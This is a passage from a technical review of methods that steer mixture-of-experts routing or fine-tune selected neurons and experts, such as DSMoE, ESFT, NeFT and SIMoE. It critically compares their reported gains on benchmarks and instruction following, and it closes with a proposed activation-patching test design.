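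These gains come mostly from changing which source the model relies on, not from added knowledge or skill. When a document stated that Google developed the iPod, the unsteered Qwen3 answered "Apple" and the steered one answered "Google". Such steering is useful if the user wants answers from the document, but in other settings it would make the model repeat the document's errors.

The test with missing answers comes closest to instruction following, because the prompt states what the model should write and when. On this test, four models gained 6 to 12 points, one lost 4, and another lost 21. Excluding experts may have made Mixtral less likely to answer from memory and more likely to take a phrase from the passage, even when it should have written "unanswerable". The faithfulness results include no runs with random experts. They also include none with a more emphatic prompt, so they don't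 show how much a sentence such as "answer only from the document" would have achieved.

### Boosting domain and driver experts

Hu and colleagues, who found that most active experts have no marked preference for a domain, also changed the weight of those that seemed to have one. They rank expert $i$ on domain $D$ by

$$S_i(D)=\big(1-H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D)$$

$A_i(D)$ is how often the router selects the expert on text from the domain. $H_i(D)$ is the average of $-p\log p$, where $p$ is the expert's routing probability, and a low value is meant to indicate certainty. With natural logarithms, $-p\log p$ never exceeds 0.37, so in the formula as printed, uncertainty can lower the score by at most 37%. The selection rate can move the score anywhere between zero and one, so the ranking depends mainly on how often the expert runs in the domain. An expert that runs often in every domain would also rank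 high unless the experimenter compares its scores across domains.

The team identifies its second kind, driver experts, by perturbing the routing scores by one unit and measuring how far the model's predictions move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distributions before and after. This finds experts that influence the output, but a large divergence can mean that the predictions got either better or worse.

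Researchers multiplied the experts' scores in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE by factors such as 1.2 to boost them or 0.8 to weaken them. On average, boosting domain experts raised accuracy by 2.08%, and boosting driver experts raised it by 3.00%. On a test of recognising emotions in television dialogue, boosting DeepSeek's domain experts raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.4%. Weakening the domain experts lowered it to 55.6%, and weakening the driver experts lowered it to 51.5%.

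The losses from weakening these experts are much larger than the gains from boosting them, the same pattern as with language-specific neurons.

Hu and colleagues also trained a small addition to the router in the last three layers. It helped DeepSeek and Qwen but not Mixtral, and it helped less than boosting selected experts did. All these tests measure task execution in emotion labelling, factual knowledge and school mathematics.

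### DSMoE and the comparison with fine-tuning

Much larger gains appear in Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* Their method, DSMoE, first estimates how strongly each token of a question affects the model's loss and labels the most influential 15% to 50% as domain-specific. It then scores each expert $e$ by

$$g(e)=P(e\mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific}\mid e)-P(\text{common}\mid e)\big]$$

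The first factor is how often the expert runs on the domain. The bracketed term compares the shares of specific and common tokens among the tokens the expert processes. DSMoE multiplies the routing weights of the highest-scoring experts by a coefficient $\alpha$.

When most tokens are common, this score can rank an expert that runs disproportionately on specific tokens below one that doesn't. If 20% of tokens are specific, an expert that runs on half of all tokens, and for which 30% of the tokens it processes are specific, scores 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.2. An expert that runs on 1% of tokens, whether specific or common, scores higher, at 0.01 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.006. The score works as intended only for experts that process mostly specific tokens. It also involves a single domain, so it can't show, for example, that an expert runs more often on mathematics than on biology.

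To test whether domain experts exist, Do and colleagues boosted only the top-ranked expert in each of ten models, with $\alpha=3$. They tested the models on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. All ten improved, by 3% to 45%, and the team concludes that every model has at least one expert specific to mathematics. The study's baselines don't include the obvious control, which is boosting a random expert.

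In the main tests, they boosted more experts. They compared DSMoE with RICE, an earlier method that boosts experts linked to markers of thinking, and with fine-tuning by LoRA, which trained parameters equal to 2.7% of the model's total. These are average accuracies, in percent, over four subjects in MMLU-Pro and three in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | RICE | Fine-tuning | DSMoE |
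|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, MMLU-Pro | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro | 63.4 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Pro | 69.8 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, GPQA | 64.4 | 54.5 | 59.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, GPQA | 51.9 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 52.5 | 53.6 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
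| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 65.6 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 |

DSMoE had the best average in every row, but the fine-tuning it beat was a weak baseline that doesn't represent what good training can achieve. Fine-tuning left three of the eight averages below the unmodified model's and lowered Qwen3-30B-Thinking's GPQA score from 51.9% to 34.2%.

Some of the unmodified scores look too low as well. GPT-OSS-120B answered 82.4% of the physics questions in MMLU-Pro correctly but only 50.2% of the chemistry questions. RICE, fine-tuning and DSMoE each raised its chemistry score to between 78% and 80%. The unmodified model probably often failed to give a usable answer, for instance because it reached its output limit while reasoning, since three such different changes are unlikely to have all improved its knowledge of chemistry. Do and colleagues mention that DSMoE can shorten reasoning, which would fit this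 explanation. If it is right, part of the gain comes from finishing the answer in the required form rather than from better chemistry.

A few of the most striking gains were measured on very few questions. On GPQA biology, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 47.4% to 84.2%, or from 9 to 16 correct answers out of 19. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 56.7% to 70.0%, or four more problems out of 30.

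The effect also depends heavily on the settings. For GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU-Pro biology, the unmodified model scored 76.4%:

| Experts boosted | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 73.6 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 74.1 |

The paper recommends boosting about 1% of all experts, which would be about eight of GPT-OSS-20B's 768, but boosting either five or ten lowered the model's accuracy. The main results use the figure for 20 experts, so the team apparently reported the best setting on the same questions it used to compare settings. With 20 experts, coefficients of 0.1 and 10 both gave 77.0%. If weakening the experts tenfold helps as much as strengthening them tenfold, differences of this size are probably noise.

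### Less planning, shorter reasoning

*Routes of Reasoning* has the strongest controls of these studies. Wang and colleagues used SteerMoE's rule to force or exclude experts linked to the six reasoning behaviours in four models: Gemma 4, Qwen3, Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used separate development questions to choose which experts to change, then tested the changes on GPQA Diamond, two mathematics benchmarks and AICrypto, a set of cryptography questions. Every configuration they chose excluded planning experts.

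The models generated fewer tokens in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median reduction of 30.4% and a maximum of 63.3%. Accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +3.3 points. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen experts made the models write more in 14 of the 16 cases and often lowered accuracy, so the effect depends on which experts are excluded.

The team also compared steering with a system prompt that asked for concise reasoning without unnecessary checks. These are the changes on the 2026 AIME problems, relative to the unmodified model:

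| Model | Tokens, prompt | Tokens, steering | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | +0.6% | −24.9% | −7.3 points | +2.2 points |
| Qwen3 | −5.7% | −22.0% | −1.7 points | +2.1 points |
| Qwen3.6 | −12.0% | −18.6% | −1.7 points | 0.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −10.0% | −30.9% | −5.4 points | +3.3 points |

Steering saved more tokens than the prompt did in all sixteen cases and was at least as accurate in fourteen. The token savings are too large to be chance, but the small gains in accuracy could be, since the models answered only 30 AIME problems, eight times each.

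Excluding planning experts shortens the reasoning because these models tend to start each new round of checking with a plan, such as trying another method. They often reach an answer early, after 8% of the reasoning in the median Qwen3.6 example, and then verify it repeatedly. In Qwen3, excluding 200 planning experts cut tokens by 22% on 100 problems. Excluding reflection experts made the text 5% longer, because it reduced expressions of doubt but not the rounds of checking.

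To see how excluding the planning experts changed Qwen3.6's reasoning, the team went back to 314 points where the model had an answer and was about to start something new. They let it continue from each point with and without those experts. With the experts, its first clear plan was to try a new approach 23 times and to wrap up 23 times. Without them, the model still made plans, but it planned to wrap up 68 times and to try something new 11 times.

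When the team excluded planning experts only after the first answer, Qwen3.6's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems rose from 84% to 97%, which doesn't fit the other results. On the full set of 500, excluding the same experts throughout changed accuracy by only 0.4 points. The smaller test used one run per problem and the larger one used three, so the 13-point gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

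Wang and colleagues describe their result as a gain in efficiency, not capability. Forcing experts linked to a behaviour did not reliably improve accuracy. Their comparison with prompting is still relevant to instruction following, because excluding the planning experts shortened the model's reasoning more than asking for short reasoning did. The request was mild, since it also said that accuracy comes first. The team didn't report combining the prompt with steering, which would show whether steering helps a model follow an instruction it has received.

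### A change of format without an instruction

None of these experiments scored a model on IFEval or a similar test of constraints. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) provide the closest evidence on the form of the text. They force a token along a path with one chosen expert per layer. To build the path, they run a few example tokens through the model and pick the expert that ranks first most often in each layer. They then add 8 to that expert's score while the model writes.

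Their format test uses the colon, which can introduce a variable's type in Python code, such as a whole number or a list, and separates hours from minutes in clock times. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends the two kinds of colon to different experts. When the team forced colons from code onto the clock-time path through layers 8 to 39, digits made up 79.2% of the characters the model wrote, compared with 8.7% without steering and 1.8% on a random path.

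So changing the routing alone can determine the form of a text. But no prompt had asked for digits, and strings such as "188108824081" are neither valid types nor times. A model asked for a time in a particular format would also need to give the right time.

Paths for topics had much less effect. The team built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to neutral English prompts. The probability of English religious words rose from about 0.12% to 0.83%, seven times the level for a random path, but the generated text hardly changed. A path for money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random-path level, but their share of the text stayed near 1%.

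Athmaram and colleagues think that formats appear in the text because they reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. In their test, steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%. If they are right, constraints that create a visible pattern, such as capitals or a list, may be easier to impose through experts than a word limit, which doesn't create one.

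### Why forcing can do worse than adjusting

Forcing an expert overrides the router on every token where the experimenter applies it. Fayyaz and colleagues point out that an expert tied to a behaviour usually runs only where that behaviour occurs, so running it throughout is probably unnecessary. Adjusting the expert's score leaves more of the choice to the router. If an expert narrowly misses selection on one token and is far behind on the next, a small bonus gets it selected only on the first. Forcing gets it selected on both, and on the second it displaces an expert that the router ranked much higher.

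Switching experts off is milder than forcing them on because the router can still choose among the experts that remain. Developers usually train these models to spread tokens over their experts, so another expert may be able to do a similar job. Fayyaz and colleagues graded the fluency of Qwen3-30B-A3B's text as they changed more and more of its experts. When they forced experts on, fluency fell after far fewer experts had been changed than when they switched experts off.

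A forced expert's weight matters as well as its selection. In Athmaram and colleagues' model, the router's top-ranked expert has a weight of about 0.42. A bonus of 8 raised this to about 0.96, leaving almost nothing for the other seven experts. The chosen expert already ranked first in every steered layer with a bonus of 6, but raising the bonus to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 13.9% to 45.7%. Much of the effect therefore came from the extra weight.

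They then set the weights of the religion experts directly. A weight of 0.42, close to a natural value, raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its normal level, though with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 9.8). A weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, had no effect. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight. The direction of the change therefore depends on which expert is chosen, and its size on the weight. Getting the benefit without the damage requires tuning the weight, which a rule that always puts an expert first doesn't allow.

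### Experts that compete within a layer

Two experts in the same layer that each help when boosted alone may not help when boosted together. In the example with four experts, forcing both C and D fills the layer's two places, so A and B don't run. This is less of a problem in a model that runs eight experts per token, but forced experts still displace experts the router would have chosen.

The weights also sum to 1, so raising one expert's weight lowers the weight of at least one other. Adding 1 to the scores of both A and B changes nothing, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. Multiplying both scores by 1.2 gives 2.4 and 1.2, with weights of 0.77 and 0.23, so B counts for less than before even though its score increased.

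Competition of this kind might explain why DSMoE's accuracy went up and down as the number of boosted experts grew, although noise could explain some of it. Experimenters have to test experts in combination, as Wang and colleagues did on their development questions, instead of ranking them by their separate effects and boosting the top twenty.

Experts in different layers don't compete for the same places, and their effects can build up. When Athmaram and colleagues steered all the middle layers, the effect was 17 to 28 times the random level. When they steered only the few experts that a concept's Chinese and English words share, it was 2 to 4 times the random level.

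### Steering vectors that change the routing

A steering vector can also change which experts run, even if the experimenter doesn't intend it to. If an experimenter adds a vector $c\,u$ to the activation $x$ before the router multiplies it by $W_g$, the scores become

$$(x+c\,u)\,W_g = x\,W_g + c\,u\,W_g$$

Suppose the router selects the top two experts, the second and third have scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and the added term raises the third's score by 0.2. The router now selects the third expert instead of the second, and the layer's output can change abruptly. A dense layer uses the same feed-forward weights with or without the vector, but in a mixture-of-experts model, some of the vector's effect, and some of its damage, may come from the change of experts.

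*RARE* (2026) aims to decouple steering from expert routing. Athmaram and colleagues, in their account of related work, describe one way to do this: keep only the part of the steering vector that doesn't affect the router's scores, for which $u\,W_g=0$. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the activation has 2,048 dimensions and each router has 128 experts, so at least 1,920 dimensions don't affect a given router's scores. But the vector stays in the residual stream and also reaches the routers of later layers. Each of these can rule out another 128 dimensions, so there may be no direction left that leaves the scores of sixteen routers unchanged. Removing part of the vector may also remove what changed the behaviour.

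The main evidence that steering vectors improve constraint compliance comes from dense models. Stolfo and colleagues, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Kang and Kim used no mixture-of-experts models in the tests described earlier. A vector that makes a dense model write in capitals might do the same in a mixture-of-experts model, but it could also send tokens to experts that handle them badly. To separate these effects, an experimenter could apply the vector twice, once letting the router choose experts as usual and once keeping the experts it chose without the vector.

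## Training only selected neurons or experts

When experimenters change neurons or routing while a model runs, they have to choose the strength of each change themselves. Training can find suitable strengths from examples of good answers, and it can also change what a neuron responds to. Training only the components tied to a task might preserve the model's other abilities. Mondal and colleagues saw no improvement from training language-specific neurons, but other teams report large gains from training selected neurons or experts.

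### Training with a mask

Ordinary training computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A mask limits these steps to the chosen weights:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,(M\odot G)$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix, $G$ holds its gradients, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The mask $M$ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the others. The model still uses the frozen weights to compute every answer, but training doesn't change them.

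The number of trained weights can be very small. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 12,288 weights, in three vectors of 4,096. Training ten neurons in each of the 32 layers, or 320 neurons, would change 3.9 million weights, about 0.05% of the model. A single expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, has about 8.7 million weights, more than twice as many as those 320 neurons combined.

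Training only a few weights doesn't necessarily save much computation, because masked training, which updates only the selected weights, usually still computes and stores gradients for the whole matrix. *NeuroAda* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by freezing the original weights and adding a separate trainable number to each selected weight. It used up to 60% less memory than masked training and, in one comparison, processed 16.6 examples per second instead of 1.1.

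### Choosing what to train

An early method, NeFT, lets a first training run pick the neurons. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Focus on Neuron*, first trained all the weights of Llama-2 7B Chat on a task. They then compared each neuron's weight vector before training, $w$, with the same vector afterwards, $w'$, using cosine similarity:

$$S=\frac{w\cdot w'}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w'\rVert}$$

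Finally, the method returns to the original model and trains only the vectors with the lowest similarity. It treats each row of a weight matrix as a separate neuron, so it can train the input vector of a neuron in the usual sense without training its output vector.

Cosine similarity measures only changes in direction. If training turns the vector (3, 4) into (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96. If training doubles the vector to (6, 8), the similarity is still 1, even though doubling a neuron's output vector has the same effect as doubling its activation. NeFT therefore misses neurons whose vectors the first run lengthened or shortened without changing their direction.

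Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked instead for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, code and mathematics in another language. For each prompt, they averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the generated answer and kept the most active neurons in each part of each layer. Neurons on all four lists became candidates. They then switched off more and more of the top-ranked candidates to find a very small set that the model can't work without.

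In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 90 "keystone neurons". Ji and colleagues also count a single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention, so these 90 hold about 370,000 weights, less than 0.005% of the model. Other sets of four prompts produced almost the same neurons. Setting all 90 to zero reduced the model's scores on four benchmarks to zero, while doing the same to 90 random neurons barely changed them.

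Keystone neurons are close to the opposite of instruction-specific ones, since the first comparison would exclude a neuron that responds only to requests for code. SPARCOM's frequency rule may still select some keystone neurons, because it doesn't exclude neurons that are active on every kind of instruction.

The simplest rule for choosing experts is to train those that the router uses most on the task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT) in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*. They run about 131,000 tokens of training data through the model and compute each expert's share of all the router's selections in its layer. They then pick experts in descending order of share until the shares sum to at least 0.2. If the top shares in a layer are 0.09, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.03, ESFT trains the first three experts and freezes the rest. A second version, ESFT-Gate,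 adds up the router's weights instead of counting selections.

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only model the team tested, this rule mostly didn't pick experts that are heavily used on every text, though it could have. Two samples from the same task shared nearly all of their six most used experts per layer, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

### Better results than full training

Xu and colleagues trained models to translate and to write summaries in another language. The table gives BLEU scores for translation, with 20,000 training examples for the first two language pairs, 4,500 for Hindi and 10,000 for Maori:

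| Method | Weights trained | English to Chinese | English to French | Hindi to Chinese | English to Maori |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 100% | 22.2 | 26.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 |
| All input and output vectors | 41% | 24.4 | 28.7 | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| LoRA | 9% | 27.2 | 33.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| NeFT | 9% | 28.7 | 34.9 | 10.7 | 13.9 |

NeFT also scored highest on most of the summarisation metrics. On Chinese summaries of English articles, it scored 24.3 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 21.9 for full training and 19.9 for LoRA.

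Full training came last in three of the four columns, so much of NeFT's lead may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. The 9% is also not a very small selection, because NeFT could choose only from the input and output vectors, which hold 41% of the weights. It trained more than a fifth of the weights it could choose from.

Ji and colleagues compared keystone training with full training on two instruction-tuned Llama models. They trained each model on 10,000 mathematics problems and, in a separate run, on 10,000 examples of judging whether content is safe. The table shows accuracy in percent. The knowledge and code scores come from the models trained on mathematics:

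| Model | Test | Untrained | Full training | Keystone only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 31.4 | 51.2 |
| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.4 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| | Judging safety | 71.5 | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| | General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| | Code | 53.2 | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 23.6 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
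| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.3 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| | Judging safety | 52.0 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| | General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.1 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| | Code | 24.6 | 33.1 | 33.9 |

Keystone training beat full training on all of these tests. In the larger model, though, it improved mathematics only slightly over no training, with eight more correct answers out of 500 on MATH500. Its advantage over full training looks impressive mainly because full training made the model worse.

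Both methods used the same learning rate, which was probably too high for full training of the larger model. A lower rate might have avoided the damage. Part of the smaller model's gain may come from learning the answer format, since the scoring accepted only boxed final answers and every training example had one.

Ji and colleagues suggest that training slightly recalibrates channels that the whole model uses. They report that the keystone weights moved by only 0.00000005 on average, about 5,000 times less than under full training. This is hard to reconcile with their optimiser, AdamW, which rescales gradients so that a typical step is close to the learning rate, here 0.00002. A single step of that size would exceed the average movement they report for all of training. The average may be so low because it includes frozen weights in the same matrices.

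The ESFT experiments were fairer to full training, because Wang, Chen and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each method. The experiments covered mathematics, code and four specialised tasks: turning spoken-style commands into JSON, summarising customer calls, predicting legal judgments and translating Cherokee. Across eight tests, the untrained model averaged 33.6, LoRA 44.9, ESFT 49.4, ESFT-Gate 50.2 and full training 51.0.

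Full training was slightly better at the target tasks in this comparison, but ESFT better preserved the model's other abilities. The average score on seven general benchmarks fell from 62.4 to 61.5 with ESFT, to 60.6 with ESFT-Gate and to 58.8 with full training. ESFT trained an average of 1.4 billion of the model's 15.7 billion weights.

### Whether the selection matters

Training only selected neurons or experts can work well simply because it changes less of the model, regardless of which components are selected. To test whether the selection matters, an experimenter has to train a random selection of the same size on the same data.

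Wang, Chen and colleagues trained random experts instead of the selected ones, keeping the number of trained experts in each layer the same. This lowered the average score by 2.8 points for ESFT and 4.4 for ESFT-Gate. Selection therefore helped, but random experts still gave about four-fifths of ESFT's gain over the model before fine-tuning and about three-quarters of ESFT-Gate's.

Most of the loss came from Cherokee translation, where random experts scored 13.5 and 20.4 points lower. Without that task, the average losses would be only 1.4 and 2.2 points. On the legal task, random experts scored 1.3 points higher than the experts ESFT chose. Choosing the right experts may matter most when the text is unlike what most experts handle.

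Besides being less relevant, random experts get less training because the router sends them fewer of the task's tokens. The result therefore can't show that only the busiest experts could learn the task, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better model.

The case for selecting experts is also weaker in models with a few large experts. When Wang, Chen and colleagues tied experts together in groups to imitate such a model, ESFT's performance fell faster than full training's.

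To test NeFT's selection rule, Xu and colleagues started with a model in which 3% of the weights were trainable, then added either more low-similarity neurons or neurons that the first training run had hardly changed. Adding low-similarity neurons consistently worked better, and performance declined as the share of hardly changed neurons grew. This shows that some neurons are worse to train than others, but the test may exaggerate the benefit of NeFT's rule because the comparison neurons weren't chosen at random.

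Other results suggest that the selection doesn't have to be exact. Training neurons chosen after only 800 steps of the first run gave a BLEU score of 28.5 for English to Chinese, compared with 28.7 for neurons chosen after the run had converged. The size of the selection made little difference either. Training 0.4% of the weights gave 27.2, training 9% gave 28.7 and training 12% gave 28.4.

The keystone neuron study compared them with random neurons only when switching neurons off, not when training them, so it doesn't show whether training 90 random neurons in the same way would also beat the poorly performing full run. The keystone neurons' importance to the model doesn't settle this, because Subramanian and colleagues found that training the highest-ranked individual weights ruined a small model, while training random weights improved it.

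The keystone study shows that training keystone neurons isn't interchangeable with amplifying them. Multiplying their outputs by a factor noticeably above or below 1 quickly reduced performance, and replacing their activations with typical fixed values reduced all four benchmark scores to zero. If training these neurons helps, it does so through changes more precise than scaling all their outputs by the same factor.

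NeuroAda instead adapts every neuron slightly. For each neuron, Zhang, Cao and colleagues choose the $k$ input weights with the largest absolute values and train an addition to each, starting from zero. With $k=1$, a neuron with input weights of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 would get one trainable addition, to the −0.9. In a 7-billion-parameter model, these additions amount to about 0.02% of the parameters. After training, the additions merge into the original weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

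When the team let a larger share of the neurons in each layer adapt, accuracy on commonsense questions and school mathematics rose steadily. They conclude that involving all neurons is beneficial and probably necessary. But if each neuron kept the same number of trainable weights, involving more neurons also meant training more weights, which could explain part of the rise. A better test would keep the total number of trainable weights fixed and vary how many neurons they are spread over.

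They also compared four rules for choosing which weights to train within each neuron: the largest values, the smallest values, the largest gradients and random choice. Average accuracy ranged only from 77.7% to 79.2% on the commonsense questions and from 35.9% to 36.5% on school mathematics, so the choice of weights within a neuron hardly mattered. Every rule gave each neuron some trainable weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of neurons matters.

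NeuroAda performed well against other methods that train few weights. It averaged 82.7% on eight commonsense tests when training 0.4% of the weights in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, which trained twice as many. Training more weights didn't always help. Llama 3 8B scored 63.7% on GSM8K with one trained weight per neuron but 47.8% with 20, perhaps because the larger change damaged a model that was already good at mathematics.

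### Constraint compliance after training

None of these gains shows that a model got better at obeying constraints in general. Xu and colleagues tested translation, summarisation and inference between sentences. Ji and colleagues tested mathematics, safety judgments, knowledge and code, and the NeuroAda experiments covered reasoning and language understanding.

ESFT's command task comes somewhat closer to testing instruction following, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference JSON exactly. ESFT-Gate raised accuracy from 16.8% to 78.6%, almost the same as training the whole model. But the model learned one fixed format from many examples, which is much narrower than following whatever format a user asks for.

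Wang, Chen and colleagues did measure IFEval, but only to see how much compliance training on other tasks would destroy. They ran each method twice, once on task data alone and once on an equal mixture of task data and general instruction data:

| Method | IFEval, task data only | IFEval, mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| LoRA | 33.4 | 38.7 |
| ESFT | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| ESFT-Gate | 40.8 | 40.2 |

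The model scored 42.5 before fine-tuning, so every method lowered compliance. ESFT preserved most of that compliance, even without the general instruction data that full training and LoRA needed to limit their losses. This makes it useful for adding a skill without making a model worse at following instructions. To test whether ESFT can improve instruction following, researchers would have to select experts using prompts with constraints and train those experts on answers that comply.

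The closest test of that idea is Chen, Wei and Schwarz (2025), in *Automatic Expert Discovery in LLM Upcycling via Sparse Interpolated Mixture-of-Experts*. Their method, SIMoE, learns which parts of a dense model to adapt during instruction tuning itself. It replaces each weight matrix with

$$W=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{8}\alpha_i\,(Z_i\odot D)$$

The original weights $W_0$ stay frozen, and all eight "experts" share one trainable change, $D$. Each mask $Z_i$ defines an expert by switching whole columns of $D$ on or off, so the experts are overlapping sets of weights, not parallel feed-forward networks. A router computes the coefficients $\alpha_i$ from the prompt. They sum to 1 and stay the same throughout the answer. If $D$ would add 0.10 to a weight, and the only two experts that include that weight have $\alpha$ values of 0.7 and 0.2, the weight rises by $(0.7 + 0.2) \times 0.10 = 0.09$.

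Training adjusts the masks together with $D$ and the router. It constrains at least 75% of the mask entries to be zero and penalizes overlap between experts. The method can change any part of the network, including attention.

SIMoE, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, scored 74.1% on IFEval. Ordinary instruction tuning of the same model on the same data scored 72.8%, and BTX, which combines separately trained experts, scored 73.1%. SIMoE's lead over ordinary tuning amounts to about seven of IFEval's 541 prompts, which could easily be chance. SIMoE also enlarges the model from about 8 to 10 billion parameters, so any real gain may come partly from the extra capacity.

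The training data made far more difference. The same base model scored 42.3% when tuned on an older set of instructions, over 30 points lower than when tuned on the newer set, which includes a collection written specifically for instruction following.

Chen and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using a 3-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar types of task. The full method scored 63.3 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 60.8 for ordinary full training. Its score fell to 61.5 when it could adapt only the feed-forward layers and to 62.5 without the limit on the masks. Adapting other parts of the network therefore helped, which counts against looking for instruction following only in feed-forward neurons. These ablations didn't compare the learned masks with random ones of the same size, so they don't show how much the choice of weights contributed.

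### Letting the instruction choose the neurons

Training can also prepare a model to use different neurons for different instructions. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small predictor that uses the prompt to choose which feed-forward neurons run. Their main aim was to make the model faster, not to improve instruction following.

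The predictor, a model with 302 million parameters, gives every neuron in the large model a score. In each layer, only a fixed number of the highest-scoring neurons contribute:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}$$

The value $m_i$ is zero for the neurons that the predictor leaves out and at most 1 for the rest. The selection stays the same for the whole answer, unlike a router's choice of experts, so a phone or laptop has to load the chosen weights only once.

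Hou and colleagues trained the predictor and the large model together. They first split ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the neurons for predicting the next chunk. They then trained on several million instructions with answers. A 9-billion-parameter model reduced to 3 billion active parameters scored about 8 points higher on code and 5 points higher on mathematics than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, and came close to the full 9-billion-parameter model. Instructions that need similar skills led to similar selections of neurons.

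This is good evidence that an instruction can be used to predict which neurons a model will need, at least once the model has been trained to work with only some of them. The reduced model still did slightly worse than the full one, so the result doesn't suggest that concentrating on those neurons improves the answers. It also doesn't show that an existing model's neurons could be divided up this way without retraining. Hou and colleagues point out that predicting which neurons to skip can seriously harm models with activation functions such as SwiGLU, which naturally leave few neurons inactive.

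A fixed selection could also poorly suit constraints that the user adds later. In training on multi-turn conversations, the predictor received only the user's first message. If a user asks for a story and later asks for it in JSON, a selection based on the first message reflects the story but not the format.

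## How to test an intervention on instruction-specific components

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether changing the selected neurons or experts improves a model's answers when the model has already received a clear instruction. The design proposed below combines methods from several studies, none of which describes or runs the whole procedure.

### Choosing a target and pairing the prompts

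The experimenter should choose either task execution or constraint compliance before selecting any components, because each needs its own score. Constraint compliance is easier to start with, since a program can check thousands of answers. Testing Zhang and colleagues' six categories would require grading the quality of summaries or the correctness of code.

Testing an intervention on components tied to a ban on commas requires versions of each request, such as "Describe the Colosseum", that differ only in the instruction. The choice of versions determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing the prompt with its Italian translation shows where a model handles the language, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark.

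It is better to compare "Use no commas" with "Use many commas" than with no instruction, because the two instructions have the same length and almost the same words. Comparing it with no instruction would pick out any component that responds to an extra sentence. The experimenter should also word each instruction in several ways, so that neurons tied to one phrase don't dominate the ranking.

### Copying activations from one run to another

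Activation patching measures what a component contributes to the difference between two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a basic version with three runs. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second prompt. The third run repeats the second but overwrites one activation with the stored value. For a single neuron, the effect is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

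where $a$ is the neuron's activation in the second run, $a+\delta$ is its activation in the first, and $M$ is a score for the output. Here $M$ could be the log probability of an obedient continuation minus that of a disobedient one.

For this experiment, the first prompt should be one on which the model obeys the ban, perhaps because the prompt states it twice, and the second should be an ordinary prompt on which the model fails. Patching then tests whether changing a neuron can repair an actual failure. The experimenter can also compare activity during the answer, token by token, by giving both runs the same opening of an answer.

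Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a behaviour and breaking it can identify different components. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, restoring either one alone does nothing, while breaking either one stops the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, while breaking only one does nothing. Backup components can also hide an effect. They cite a case in which backups made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed. The experimenter should therefore patch in both directions and test both single neurons and groups.

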